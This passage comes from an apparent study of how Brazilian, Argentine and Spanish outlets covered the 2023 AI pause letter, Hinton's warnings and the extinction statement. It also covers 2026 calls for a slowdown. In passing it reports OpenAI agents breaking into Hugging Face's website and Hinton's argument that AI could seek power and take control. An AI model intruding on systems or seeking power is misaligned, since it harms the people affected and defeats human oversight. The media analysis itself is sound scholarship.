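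Nakagawa plainly agrees with him. She says his comparisons are entirely valid, including the one of the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. She calls his remark that people cannot learn from this mistake because they will be dead "shocking, but realistic", and ends by telling readers that the warning is no April Fools' joke. Because she expresses the alarm herself, her piece is a clearer example of alarm than anything in Ribeiro's collection.

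She also overstated Yudkowsky's case. He wrote in Time that many researchers who had studied the problem expected everyone to die, but she reported this as a consensus among them, "without exaggeration".

Near the end of the report, as the institute republished it, Yudkowsky says that people deserve to hear honestly what stopping would require, but the report omits his explanation and moves to his closing lines. In Time he had called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data center that violated the ban. Readers of the report therefore missed his answer to the futility argument and the part of the article that had most shocked readers in English.

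Yudkowsky's explanation of why nobody stops is close to Bianchi's. Researchers who fear the technology keep working on it because they believe others would continue without them. Bianchi concluded that a pause would not happen, while Yudkowsky concluded that the rest of humanity would have to step in and stop everyone at once.

### What the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos republished

The Jesuit priest Inácio Neutzling directs the institute, which belongs to Unisinos, a university in São Leopoldo in the far south of Brazil. The institute's website republishes articles from newspapers, magazines and blogs, many in translation, with the original source and date at the top. In the spring of 2023 its editors republished articles on all three warnings, including one from El País on the extinction statement.

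The most important of these for Brazilian readers was probably the reply to the pause letter by Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), which the institute published in Portuguese on 3 April, three days after the original. Reports in English had mostly quoted a phrase or two from it, but the translation gave readers its whole argument about hype and distraction. The four researchers named three harms that the letter ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media that reproduce oppression and damage the supply of information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that language exaggerating what the systems can do leads people to trust the output and to blame the machine instead of the company that built it.

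They were also dismayed by the letter's favorable press. They objected that its footnote of precedents treated eugenics, which had already harmed real people, as merely "potentially catastrophic". They did not want technology executives or academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make the decisions, and said that migrants facing digital border controls, artists whose work companies had taken and gig workers should have a say.

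Gebru and colleagues also rejected the futility argument. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was a set of decisions people made for profit, not a predetermined path, and that regulation could change those decisions. They agreed with Bianchi about the motive but drew a different conclusion from it. The translation's one small flaw is that it explains the English word "hype" as "modismo", a passing fashion, which loses the sense of exaggeration that the argument depends on.

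Deutsche Welle (2023), the German broadcaster, reported Hinton's warnings under a subheading that said he advocated a pause in development. Within days, Hinton was calling a pause unrealistic. The institute also published commentaries on the pause letter by the Slovenian philosopher Žižek (2023) and by Savagnone (2023), who directed the Archdiocese of Palermo's office for culture. Žižek expected AI to end capitalism as we know it, and Savagnone noted that the letter had caused fierce controversy.

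The institute's selection shows that every reading of the warnings was available in Portuguese within about five weeks of the pause letter, but it is poor evidence of how common each one was. A few editors with a strong interest in social questions chose the texts. They took several from abroad, either because Brazilian newspapers were not publishing that kind of commentary or because they preferred the foreign texts.

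### CartaCapital and data colonialism

In *Na cadeia algorítmica do colonialismo digital em tempos do ChatGPT*, Maciel, Silva and colleagues (2022) did a content analysis of 12 articles that CartaCapital, a left-wing weekly magazine, published in print or online between December 2022 and May 2023. They searched the magazine's website for "inteligência artificial" and kept the articles that dealt directly with the subject. The journal issue is dated 2022, but they were still consulting the articles in June 2023.

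They interpreted the articles through theories about technology and power. One is surveillance capitalism, the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business in which companies offer free services, record what people do and sell the resulting profiles to anyone who wants to influence those people. Another is data colonialism, which they take from the Brazilian sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira. In this view, platforms extract data from people in countries like Brazil much as colonial powers extracted raw materials, and the profit goes to companies in richer countries.

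The study sorts passages from the articles into three categories: risks (28 passages), regulation (21), and capital, meaning the interests and rivalries of the large companies (11). It concludes that CartaCapital took a critical position on AI.

Of the three warnings, only Hinton's appears in the list of headlines. André Lucena, an intern at the magazine, reported it on 2 May. A translated article of 24 May by the British columnist John Naughton, "A scientist and his Frankenstein", may be about Hinton too. The extinction statement came out only a day before the study's period ended on 31 May. On 31 May the magazine published an AFP story about the voluntary code of conduct that O Globo also covered.

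CartaCapital presented the pause letter's best-known words, "profound risks to society and humanity", as a quotation from Hinton. Lucena's article, as quoted in the study, says Hinton used them in his interview with the New York Times. DW's agency-based report makes the same mistake, so Lucena may well have taken it from an agency. The phrase is the most common risk in the study, with eight passages.

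The magazine's critical position also came partly from abroad. Maciel and colleagues report that half the articles came from AFP and that three-quarters had an international perspective. Editors choose which agency stories to run, but many other outlets could run the same ones.

The theories are the researchers' and not necessarily the magazine's. The study reports no article that called the warnings of a future catastrophe a distraction, and the researchers don't call them that either, although anyone who believes that platforms are already exploiting Brazilians' data has an obvious reason to. The researchers cite Hinton as an example of the risks, then discuss how social media companies shape behavior. They classify three passages of "apocalyptic concerns" under capital instead of risks, which looks like a first step toward treating the warnings as hype, but they don't explain why.

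### Brazilians who called it hype

Technology journalists would be the natural people to make the hype and distraction arguments in Brazil. Tecnoblog, Manual do Usuário, Núcleo and Tilt, the technology section of the portal UOL, all have specialist writers. No study seems to have examined their coverage of the three warnings, so it is unclear how often they made these arguments. The clearest Brazilian examples of the arguments come from academics.

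*Inteligência artificial e saúde* (2023), a commentary published in a journal of the public health foundation Fiocruz while the warnings were still news, said that visions of AI destroying or saving humanity had been part of the field from the beginning. It said these visions had seemed dormant because neither the great promises nor the great catastrophes had arrived, but were now gaining strength again. It also said that many of the apocalyptic forecasts were cynically exploited.

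Bernardo (2025) argued in *Entre Utopias e Distopias*, a conference paper from the São Paulo business school ESPM, that executives of AI companies used exaggerated stories about a coming superintelligence as marketing. Bernardo started from the American writer Erik J. Larson's view that general AI was not currently technically achievable, and reasoned that talk of superintelligence had to serve some other purpose.

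The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, perhaps Brazil's best-known scientist, held a similar view of the technology. Revista Fórum's *IA* (2025) summarized his position as "neither a panacea nor the end of times", though he was discussing AI in general and not the three warnings. In July 2023 the magazine had reported his incorrect prediction that ChatGPT would disappear as quickly as it had grown.

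In *Da inteligência coletiva à democracia aumentada*, an essay published by the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, Fortes and Cocco (2026) attacked this kind of skepticism as denialism. They cited a 2026 case in which a 23-year-old without advanced training gave GPT-5.4 Pro a conjecture that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had made in 1966. The model's answer was badly written but contained an idea that specialists had not applied to the problem, and mathematicians used it to prove the conjecture. Fortes and Cocco argued that critics could not dismiss the lively debate among AI's developers and funders as hypocritical marketing. They were equally critical of those who presented AI as a general threat to human life.

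Their examples seriously weaken Bernardo's starting point, because it is harder to accuse the executives of exaggerating when the systems keep improving. They are less useful for judging motive, since a company can advertise with a true statement.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Brazilian outlets covered the subject again in 2026. *Líderes em IA alertam que a indústria precisa de uma desaceleração* (Estado de Minas, 2026), published by the Belo Horizonte newspaper, was an AFP story, like much of the 2023 coverage. The next day, 30 July, Fischer (2026) reported for the technology site Canaltech, in *Big Techs pedem ajuda para frear IAs antes que seja tarde demais*, that more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help slow development. The headline attributed the employees' request to the companies themselves and stated its urgency ("before it is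 too late") as fact.

In September the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown. Caparroz (2026), in *CEOs dizem que está na hora de frear o avanço da IA*, wrote for VC I.A., a site of the magazine publisher Abril, that Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and said that Anthropic would control the pace of its own development. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2023 pause letter could not cite an incident like this. Amodei feared that more capable agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Musk replied within an hour that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed.

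Caparroz describes executives asking for a collective slowdown, which is consistent with Bianchi's argument. Bianchi expected the profit motive to keep everyone going because nobody would stop while others continued, and executives who think that way would ask for everyone to slow down together. Only Amodei's promise about Anthropic's own pace would count against Bianchi, if the company kept it to its own disadvantage.

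Veja's *Pioneiros da IA assinam manifesto por ‘mudanças imediatas’ de segurança* (2026), about another open letter in October, reads much like coverage from March 2023. The headline quotes the demand for "immediate changes" to safety and attributes it to pioneers of AI, and the summary mentions more than 200 specialists, including one of the technology's "fathers".

The news site Jornal GGN was more skeptical of the companies. In *Apelo por pausa no desenvolvimento de IA expõe limites da autorregulação*, Bezerra (2026) reported the opinion of Gabriela Ramos, who had overseen UNESCO's work on AI ethics. She accepted that the companies needed time to assess the risks, but did not want them to control the oversight. Osório had raised a similar problem in Estadão in 2023, asking who could guarantee that anyone would keep such a promise.

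## Clarín, La Nación and other Argentine news sites

Researchers have studied how Clarín and La Nación, Argentina's two best-known newspapers, write about AI, but nobody seems to have collected their articles on the three warnings. Searches for Clarín's name alongside each warning returned no articles by the paper, though it may well have covered them. The only evidence on Clarín is two content analyses of AI coverage in general. Most of the individual articles found come from El Cronista, a business daily in Buenos Aires, and La Voz del Interior, the leading newspaper of Córdoba.

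### AI in the Argentine press before the pause letter

For a study published in the journal Dixit, Sandoval (2024) collected articles on 28 February and 1 March 2023, four weeks before the first reports of the pause letter. His results therefore describe the coverage Argentine readers were used to before the warnings.

He searched Google for articles on AI, robots and automation in La Nación, Clarín, Infobae, the left-leaning Página/12 and MDZ Online, a site from Mendoza. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 1,263 articles, the oldest from 2001. He analyzed all of them by computer and coded a sample of 295 by hand.

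Nearly two-thirds of the articles in the sample mentioned some hope about the technology, and only about a third mentioned a fear. The most common hope was comfort (machines would make work easier), and the most common fear was obsolescence (machines would take people's jobs). Businesspeople made up 42% of the sources, academics and scientists 34%, and officials about 5%. Half of the articles that Sandoval could place geographically were about events in the United States. The pause letter was an easy story for editors used to hearing about AI from American executives, because several famous ones had signed it.

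Sandoval could not tell where a third of the sample came from, and suspected that much of that third was lightly edited company press material. On 22 February, for example, Infobae and Clarín both announced Spotify's new AI disc jockey. Clarín produced only 39% of its articles itself, and La Nación produced half of its own.

Some of the computer results are weaker. A program that rates sentences from very negative to very positive also found a favorable tone, but in Spanish its ratings match a human's only 58% of the time. Sandoval also found that the five outlets used almost the same vocabulary, and thought that different points of view would have required different words. But articles on one subject share most of their words whatever the writers think. He also removed very common words before comparing, and lists of such words usually include "no", so the comparison could have treated a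 sentence saying that robots will take people's jobs as identical to one saying that they won't.

### Azzara's hundred articles

*Encuadres en la cobertura sobre IA en Argentina* (Azzara, 2023) studies 100 articles that mention artificial intelligence, published from 22 February to 17 June 2023, the months in which the warnings appeared. Azzara took 20 articles each from Infobae, TN, Clarín, La Nación and A24, the five most widely used news sites in Argentina according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey. All were on their site's list of "most relevant" articles in the second week of June.

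Azzara first sorted each article by its main topic. More than half were about AI in industry, more efficient tools or better ways of working. Many, especially at Infobae, explained how to get and use a new tool, while TN and La Nación ran more articles than the other sites about images and posts for social media. Twenty-three articles were entirely about AI's effect on the future of humanity, and 16 of these were bleak.

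Azzara then looked for four frames: the effect on work and production, content for social media and leisure, consequences for the future, and regulation and limits. One article could contain several frames, and he recorded whether each was positive or negative. The future was the most common frame, and it was mostly hopeful across all 100 articles.

These results can both be right because they count different things. Suppose an article explains how to write a job application with ChatGPT and ends by promising that everyone will soon work less. It isn't one of the 23 because its topic is a tool, but it still presents the future favorably. If the overall result is a simple count, the other 77 articles could have made it favorable with as few as ten more hopeful mentions of the future than bleak ones, since the 23 included sixteen bleak articles and at most seven hopeful ones.

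Bad news about the future therefore tended to get its own article, while good news was mentioned in passing. The count doesn't show which made the stronger impression on readers. Infobae's coverage had shown a similar mixture of hope and fear before the warnings. It had the highest ratio of hopes to fears in Sandoval's sample, at 2.3 to one, but its most common fear was a revolt of the machines.

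The sampling rule makes the figure of 16 out of 23 hard to interpret. Azzara collected the articles about two weeks after the extinction statement. If the sites' lists favored recent articles, the sample contains too much about extinction and exaggerates how gloomy the coverage was over the whole period. If they instead favored articles that people kept opening, the sample contains too little about the warnings, because instructions for using a chatbot stay useful for months, while a report on what Hinton said on 1 May is soon out of date. Azzara could not see how the sites chose their lists. He browsed through a VPN to limit personalized results, and accepted that other researchers would find it very hard to assemble the same sample.

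He also doesn't report how many of the 16 bleak articles were about the warnings. At least one probably was, but the study is better evidence of what five sites were promoting in mid-June than of how they had covered the news since March.

None of Clarín's 20 articles was solely about regulation. This is a little surprising, because the European Parliament voted on its AI law on 14 June, and the other sites' articles on regulation were mostly about the European Union. But 20 articles are very few. If one in ten of Clarín's AI articles had been solely about regulation, a random selection of 20 would still include none about 12% of the time.

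When regulation did come up, the sites mostly treated it unfavorably. Some articles criticized how governments were approaching it, and others rejected regulation altogether as a loss of freedom. The pause letter also asked for regulation, so a writer could oppose the letter on these grounds without thinking it was hype, a distraction or futile.

### A bogeyman in La Nación

A week after the first reports of the pause letter, La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial y el futuro del empleo* opened with the question of whether anyone could check that researchers were observing the pause, since thousands of people, probably with little contact with one another, were doing the work. The columnist called the question relevant but did not pursue it, so he hinted that a pause would be futile without arguing the point.

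The doubt also rests on a misunderstanding, because the letter covered only the very largest training runs. Monitoring the few companies that can afford them is hard, but a much smaller job than monitoring thousands of researchers.

The rest of the column is about jobs. The columnist called the fear that AI would end human work a "cuco", the bogeyman of children's stories, and said that admirers of Jules Verne and Isaac Asimov believed it but history contradicted it. He relied on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which progress destroys some activities and creates others. Electric lamps replaced candles and computers replaced typewriters, yet more people work today than 50, 100 or 200 years ago.

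This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every new machine permanently raises unemployment, but it is weaker against the pause letter, whose signers worried about machines that could compete with people at general tasks. Displaced workers found other occupations in the past because people still did some things better than machines. The columnist seems to have seen this difficulty. He added that his own students would be able to compete with AI because he taught them to face problems in general and not particular ones, which assumes that AI would remain bad at general problem-solving.

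The column comes closest to interpreting the letter as hype, because the columnist treated one of the letter's fears as exaggerated, but he did not accuse the signers of commercial motives. He mentioned that the pause was meant to prevent "possible irreparable catastrophes" but did not discuss the loss of control.

### Musk's letter in El Cronista

El Cronista covered the pause letter as a story about Elon Musk. Judging by the article's web address, the headline was about Musk predicting the world's next catastrophe. In the first sentence, he "lashed out" at AI as one of the greatest risks to the future of civilization.

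The article is much less alarming than its headline and simply reports the news. A few lines down, the reporter explains that Musk had made the remark about civilization some months earlier, and gives the rest of it, in which he said that AI was neither positive nor negative and held great promise as well as great danger. The remaining text quotes the letter and lists other signers, including Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. Like the BBC article in Folha, it leaves out Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

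A second El Cronista story does name Bengio, but it gets the request wrong. The reporter wrote that the signers had sent OpenAI a letter asking it to stop updating ChatGPT for six months. The letter asked every lab to pause only the training of more powerful systems, so OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT running and improved it in other ways. El Cronista's edition for Spain reported the request correctly.

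One subheading in the second story reads "The dangers to humanity of ChatGPT", which presents the danger as fact and links it to a product many readers already used. The paragraphs beneath it only repeat what the letter said. The reporter quoted no critics and ended with the signers' hope that society would enjoy "a long AI summer".

Critics got more space in an article that El Cronista republished from the business magazine Apertura. It begins in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute invited AI experts to Puerto Rico for a long weekend to set an agenda for the field. The open letter they produced was mostly optimistic and said that ending disease and poverty was not unthinkable. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, who attended and later helped write the pause letter, explained that in 2015 no giant companies were competing with one another.

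The article contains a distraction reading through unnamed critics, who thought that the institute had done harm by concentrating on the wrong concerns. The hype reading is the writer's own. It consists of two separate arguments:

- Predictions that AI will end poverty and warnings that it will end civilization both spread the idea that Silicon Valley is building something more powerful than ordinary people can understand.
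- OpenAI said that it kept its technology closed because releasing it widely was dangerous, and the writer found it hard not to notice that this caution also suited the company's commercial interests.

The second argument is stronger, because OpenAI did benefit from keeping its technology away from competitors. But it concerns OpenAI's secrecy, and OpenAI had not issued the letter. The writer supported the first argument by noting that Silicon Valley had also overestimated virtual reality, voice assistants and blockchain. That comparison looks weak now, since none of them improved the way AI has.

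The article also quotes Joelle Pineau, head of AI research at Meta, who found it puzzling that the people calling AI very dangerous were the ones who had the information about it. Her point is fair, but Meta was a competitor of OpenAI. It had given researchers access to one of its models, whose code soon spread across the internet, so a public preference for openness suited Meta just as caution suited OpenAI. The writer identified Pineau as a rival and treated the dispute as the latest round of an old argument in Silicon Valley.

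Aguirre and Pineau both worked in North America. In May, the Argentine journalist Massare (2023) asked what place Latin America could have in the new order that AI was creating. His article for El Dipló, the Southern Cone edition of Le Monde diplomatique, presents a critical declaration by researchers on how the region should use, regulate and develop the technology. The danger in its title, *Automatización y dependencia* ("Automation and dependence"), resembles the data colonialism that researchers had seen in CartaCapital's articles in Brazil.

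### Two portraits of Hinton

El Cronista published its own stories about Hinton's departure from Google and a translated profile from the Financial Times. Judging by the web address, the headline of one of its own stories described him as "fed up with Google" and warning of a "catastrophic danger". Nothing in the story's text supports the claim that he was fed up with Google.

| | El Cronista's own story | El Cronista's translation of the Financial Times |
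|---|---|---|
| Why he left | To speak more freely and join AI's critics | To speak more freely, because he would not criticize his employer in public |
| Google's conduct | Not discussed | "Very responsible" at first, then under pressure from Microsoft |
| His life's work | Part of him regrets it | He does not really regret it |
| Nearer dangers | Fake photos and videos, described as his greatest fear; lost jobs | Disinformation, lost jobs, growing inequality |
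| Long-term danger | Machines will soon surpass the human brain | Humanity may be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence |
| Other people quoted | None | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |

The profile begins in 2018, when Hinton objected to Google's work for the US military. More than 4,000 colleagues signed a letter of protest, but he spoke privately to Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Bengio said that Hinton could have stayed at Google and spoken out, but was too loyal to do so. That is almost the opposite of being fed up with his employer. This loyalty also helps explain why he had not signed the pause letter. He told the New York Times that he didn't want to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

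Hinton made both statements about regret. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Two days after that interview appeared, he told a conference audience that he didn't really regret it, because nobody could have foreseen the current stage of AI. The El Cronista reporter may have written the story before Hinton's second statement. Even so, the story makes him seem more repentant than the profile does.

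The worst error in El Cronista's story was to put Hinton's remark that companies or countries could work on AI in secret under a subheading about whether AI could boost the development of nuclear weapons. Hinton was explaining why a ban would be difficult to enforce, but the placement made him seem to hint that AI might help somebody build a bomb.

The article with the catastrophic headline contains less about catastrophe than the much calmer profile. It describes fake images as Hinton's greatest fear, although he had called them his immediate fear, and does not mention extinction. The profile includes his remark that humanity might be a passing phase, and explains that he had recently come to think the existential risk was closer. It also gives more space to harms that readers might see sooner, especially his fear that AI would make the rich richer and the poor poorer, and society more violent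 as a result.

A second story by El Cronista's own staff used the phrase "alarming warning" in its headline and put Hinton's remarks about autonomous weapons under the subheading "Killer robots". The reporter wrote that Hinton had "recognized" the profound risks of these technologies, which implies that the risks are real. The story leans towards alarm, though most of its text is quotation.

This story gives one of Hinton's reasons, which the other story leaves out. He had told the BBC that many copies of a digital system can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 100,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. Without such an explanation, readers could judge his warning only by his reputation.

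Later in May, El Cronista collected the "alarming arguments" of leading specialists in one article. It quotes the data analyst Juan Graña, who had told CNN en Español that there were two groups of warnings: apocalyptic ones about the destruction of humanity, and more realistic ones about jobs and disinformation. This distinction brings the article close to the view that the apocalyptic warnings are a distraction, but most of the article is about them.

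The article begins with Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google dismissed after he said its chatbot had become conscious, and adds that specialists rejected the idea. Placing him first makes the pause letter look like a continuation of his claim, although the letter does not depend on machines being conscious. The reporter also dated the letter to February and described it as a request to pause the use of AI. In a garbled sentence about Hinton, the reporter wrote that AI, rather than the average person, would no longer be able to know what is true.

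El Cronista covered the extinction statement by translating a Financial Times report. The article relays the statement without commentary and gives more background than El Cronista's own articles on the pause letter. It lists misinformation, prejudice and the replacement of workers as problems people already saw in AI products, and mentions that some of the researchers cited in the pause letter had criticized the letter. Dan Hendrycks explains in the article that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message.

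The report also names two Microsoft executives among the signers, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Their signatures slightly complicate the argument that big technology companies played down the danger, although Microsoft's chief executive did not sign.

### La Voz del Interior

La Voz is the only Argentine newspaper here whose own opinion of a warning is clear, because it published an editorial about the pause letter. La Voz said that AI was still far from replacing human reasoning and moral questioning, but that the speed of progress was worrying because of its effects on society, culture, the economy and work.

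They proposed regulation based on five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in May 2019. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect the law and human rights, be transparent, work safely throughout its life, and have someone accountable for it. The editorial credits the principles to the OECD's member countries and does not mention that Argentina, though not a member, had endorsed them too.

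The editorial doesn't say whether the labs should pause. It ends in mild alarm, warning that irresponsible use could create a danger "as serious as it is difficult to define". The vagueness fits the remedies listed just before, which address discrimination, secrecy and faulty systems but not machines that escape control.

La Voz covered Hinton in its section for viral stories. Its report says he had publicly said he was unhappy with Google's ethical standards, which seems inconsistent with his tweet calling the company very responsible. Part of the text came from TN, a news channel that belongs to the same media group as La Voz and Clarín.

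The reporter added that Google employees had said the company's chatbot, Bard, could "cause injuries and deaths". The original complaint, which Bloomberg had reported in April, was about Bard's bad advice on scuba diving. In an article about Hinton's fears, it sounds like a warning about a machine turning on people. Bad diving advice was a real danger, but it was closer to the present dangers that critics of the pause letter wanted newspapers to cover.

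Unlike El Cronista's two stories, this one keeps the New York Times' sentence about the experts who considered the threat hypothetical. The reporter followed it immediately with Hinton's reply that the race between the companies would become global unless governments agreed on international rules.

La Voz also carried an AP story explaining what worried Hinton, of a kind that many outlets across the region ran. It gives the fullest account of his reasoning in these Argentine articles. The human brain has about 100 trillion neural connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and about a trillion. Yet Hinton thought that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any person, which suggested to him that it might have a much better way of learning. The Spanish text mistakenly gives the lower figure for ChatGPT as 500,000, which would have confused readers who took it literally.

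Knowing more facts with fewer connections does not prove that a system reasons better, but AP quoted nobody who said so. One subheading reads that AI is "probably already smarter than us", without attributing the opinion to Hinton, and the writer calls the misuse of such systems by hostile governments a hair-raising possibility. Both support reading the article as alarmed. The writer was more doubtful about remedies. Hinton had suggested a treaty like the one banning chemical weapons, and AP pointed out that the chemical weapons treaty had not prevented the Syrian government's probable use of chlorine and sarin in 2017 and 2018.

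Unlike DW and CartaCapital, AP correctly attributed the phrase about "profound risks" to the pause letter.

### From 2023 to 2026

When Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, El Cronista contrasted the news with his signing of the pause letter four months earlier. Its headline, which said the richest man of all would reveal the true nature of the world, was a joke about the company's stated aim of understanding the universe. The reporter noted that Musk had not made clear how he would do this or what he would sell. Readers could easily conclude that he had wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up, although the reporter did not accuse him of it.

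There is no good evidence of how Clarín and La Nación later wrote about the three warnings. La Nación kept publishing opinion articles about the dangers of AI, but they dealt with more everyday concerns. A column in La Nación (2024) compared AI to a nanny, whom a mother wants to be intelligent and loving, but not so much that the child prefers the nanny to her. The column was about work, and cited the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati's view that AI would affect every area of it. This was a shift from the paper's bogeyman of April 2023, although a columnist doesn't speak for the paper.

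La Nación gave its own view in a September 2025 editorial, *Dilemas que provoca la inteligencia artificial*. The editorial discusses the fake news and deepfakes that were circulating during Argentina's elections, and the Royal Spanish Academy's concern for the language. By then, its writers could treat machine-made propaganda, which the pause letter had warned about, as a problem that readers had already seen.

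El Cronista covered Hinton repeatedly. After he won the Nobel Prize, it recalled his resignation from Google under a headline about his "chilling prediction" of extinction, though he had put the chance of extinction at 20%. A later story reported his prediction that 2026 would bring mass layoffs.

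## El País and its American edition

Most of the Brazilian and Argentine reports on Hinton came, directly or indirectly, from the New York Times. But El País interviewed him itself, and Fox Business relayed the English version to American readers in *Hinton issues another AI warning*.

El País is a Spanish daily with its main newsroom in Madrid. Since 2013 it has also published an American edition, run from Mexico City with reporters and columnists in several Latin American countries. The Spanish newsroom runs the technology section, whose articles also appear in the American edition. El País closed its Brazilian edition in December 2021, so in 2023 people who wanted its articles in Portuguese relied on republishers such as the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos.

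The technology section in Spain produced four of six El País articles on the warnings: the first reports on the pause letter and on Hinton, the interview, and a long analysis in June. The fifth is a column by a researcher in Alicante. The sixth, on the extinction statement, has no byline in its Portuguese version, so it could have come from either newsroom. None of the six is known to be by a Latin American author. But they are not a representative sample of the paper's coverage, and columnists in the American edition may well have discussed the warnings at the time or since.

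### The interview with Hinton

El País's first headlines were fairly careful. On 29 March, judging by the article's web address, the paper reported that AI experts were demanding a six-month brake on "the uncontrolled race of the ChatGPTs". That wording is closer to the letter than the Rio Times's was, although it uses one company's product as the name for a whole class of systems. The headline on 2 May reported that the "godfather" of AI was leaving Google and warning of the technology's dangers. Both headlines attribute the warning to the people who gave it, so on that evidence the paper was simply relaying what they said.

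Manuel G. Pascual then interviewed Hinton by video call, and El País published the interview on 7 May. Manau reprints it in *Algorismes responsables?*, a booklet for schools from a cultural center in Barcelona. When he spoke to the New York Times, Hinton had begun with fake images and lost jobs. With Pascual, he covered fake news, jobs and inequality in a few sentences, then said he was concentrating on a different, existential danger.

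Hinton had always assumed that AI researchers were making imperfect imitations of the brain. In the previous few months he had come to think that digital intelligence might be the better kind, because copies of one system can pool what they learn, a point he had also made to the BBC. People can't do this because each brain has different connections, so a detailed map of those in Hinton's brain would be no use to Pascual.

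Hinton then argued that evolution gave people goals such as avoiding injury and eating enough, but that engineers have to give a machine its goals, and somebody will always want to build robot soldiers. He reasoned that a robot soldier works better if it can set goals of its own, and that an intelligent machine with that ability would soon learn that it gets more done if it has more power. His argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. When Pascual asked about Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had thought Google's chatbot was conscious, Hinton said that whether machines could take control and whether they were conscious were separate questions, and that only the first interested him.

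Pascual also asked whether a system that lacked intuition could be intelligent. Hinton answered by asking which he would choose if he had to believe either that all cats are female and all dogs male, or the reverse. Both are absurd, but Hinton thought most people in his culture would choose female cats. He said they do so without using logic, because their brains represent cats and women, and dogs and men, with similar patterns of activity, and that deep learning works in the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that machines have no intuition, but it also illustrates a complaint of the letter's critics, since the network in this case has absorbed a stereotype.

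Hinton called the pause letter "completely naive", though he granted that it drew attention to the problem. He argued that governments could agree treaties on nuclear weapons because everyone understood that everyone would lose a nuclear war, but that work on AI is easier to hide. He wanted governments to insist on labels for fake images, and developers to put as much effort into safety as into making the technology more capable. Pascual got him to admit that he did not know how to make developers do this under capitalism. This is a serious gap, because a company that spends half its effort on safety risks falling behind one that doesn't. The competition that Hinton thought made a pause unrealistic also works against his own proposal.

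The weakest part of the article is Pascual's introduction. Pascual credits Hinton with coining the concept of a neural network in 1972, although researchers had proposed such networks in the 1940s and built simple ones in the 1950s. Pascual also writes that Hinton believed AI could end civilization "in a matter of years", which combines two separate statements from the interview. Hinton gave five to 20 years for AI to overtake human intelligence, adding that he had little confidence in this forecast because his earlier one had been wrong. He also said there was a chance that nobody could prevent a bad ending, but he didn't give a date for that.

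Pascual attributes the warnings of danger to Hinton, so the article relays Hinton's views, including his futility argument. It leans towards alarm in places, as when Pascual asks a question that treats Lemoine's case as a possible omen of "what was coming at us".

### Oliver's case against the letter

Four days before the interview, El País had published a column by Nuria Oliver, the scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante. In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver (2023) made the distraction argument at length and said that readers could not understand the pause letter without knowing about longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future. As she described it, longtermists think of progress as trillions of digital beings living in a vast simulation, with a friendly and all-powerful AI to help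 them colonize space, and this belief can justify neglecting poverty today as long as poverty does not threaten the digital future.

This is a fair objection to some longtermists, but it doesn't address most of the case for the letter. A person who cares only about the eight billion people now alive has enough reason to worry about a machine that might kill them. Hinton doesn't mention future people in his argument, and there is no mention of digital people in the letter.

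Oliver's practical objections are stronger. She asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean when OpenAI kept GPT-4's capabilities secret. The institute could answer that it meant the size of the training run, but OpenAI had not published that either. She also thought it was impossible to design a governance system in six months, since the European Union had been working on its AI law for more than two years. Yudkowsky had also called six months too short, but he wanted a far longer pause, while Oliver wanted the discussion to move to other issues.

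Her list of neglected problems includes the use of data without consent, discrimination, carbon emissions, invented facts, and the concentration of power in a few companies. She said these were "noticeably absent" from the letter, which is only partly right. The letter's first question was about propaganda and untruth, and it said unelected technology leaders should not decide such questions for everybody. It did omit the badly paid workers who label data and correct AI systems. Oliver noted that many of them are in developing countries. She gave the point only one clause, but a Latin American columnist could have built a whole article on it, because many Venezuelans took up this work during their country's economic crisis.

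Like Gebru and colleagues, she rejected the idea that the AI race was inevitable, and blamed it on companies' decisions and on societies that had been slow to regulate them. This is hard to reconcile with her opposition to the letter. If companies and governments chose the race, they could also choose to interrupt it, which is what the letter's defenders needed people to believe. By contrast, Hinton, in his interview that weekend, shared the fears expressed in the letter but thought its remedy hopeless.

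### The report on the extinction statement

El País (2023) reported the extinction statement on the day the Center for AI Safety released it. The article opens by stating that AI poses a "risk of extinction" for humanity, as catastrophes like nuclear war or a pandemic do, and attributes the claim to 350 executives, researchers and engineers only in the next sentence. The Portuguese translation is rough, so small points of wording may be the translator's.

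The second sentence calls the statement the signers' "conclusions", which suggests that they had investigated something together, but the statement gives only a judgment about priorities, without evidence or reasoning. The subheading says that the signers compare the technology with the pandemic or nuclear war. They had asked governments to give the risks similar priority, which is slightly different, because a person can want equal attention for two dangers without thinking them equally likely.

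The writer quotes only people who were worried. The first quotation is from Altman, who had told the US Senate two weeks earlier that if the technology went wrong, it could go very wrong. The pause letter and Hinton follow. Nobody asks why the head of a company would warn people about his own product. The writer mentions that Musk, who signed the March letter, was also a founder of OpenAI, but does not comment on it. The article gives the number of signers of that letter as more than a thousand, a figure that was two months out of date.

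The article also makes Hinton's statements sound more definite than they were. The writer reports that he left Google because he believed AI could end civilization in a matter of years, "as he confessed to El País". But the line about civilization came from Pascual's introduction, not from Hinton. The article also repeats the forecast of five to 20 years but omits Hinton's remark that he did not much trust it. In three weeks, the newspaper had turned its own reporter's loose summary into a confession, with no agency or foreign outlet involved.

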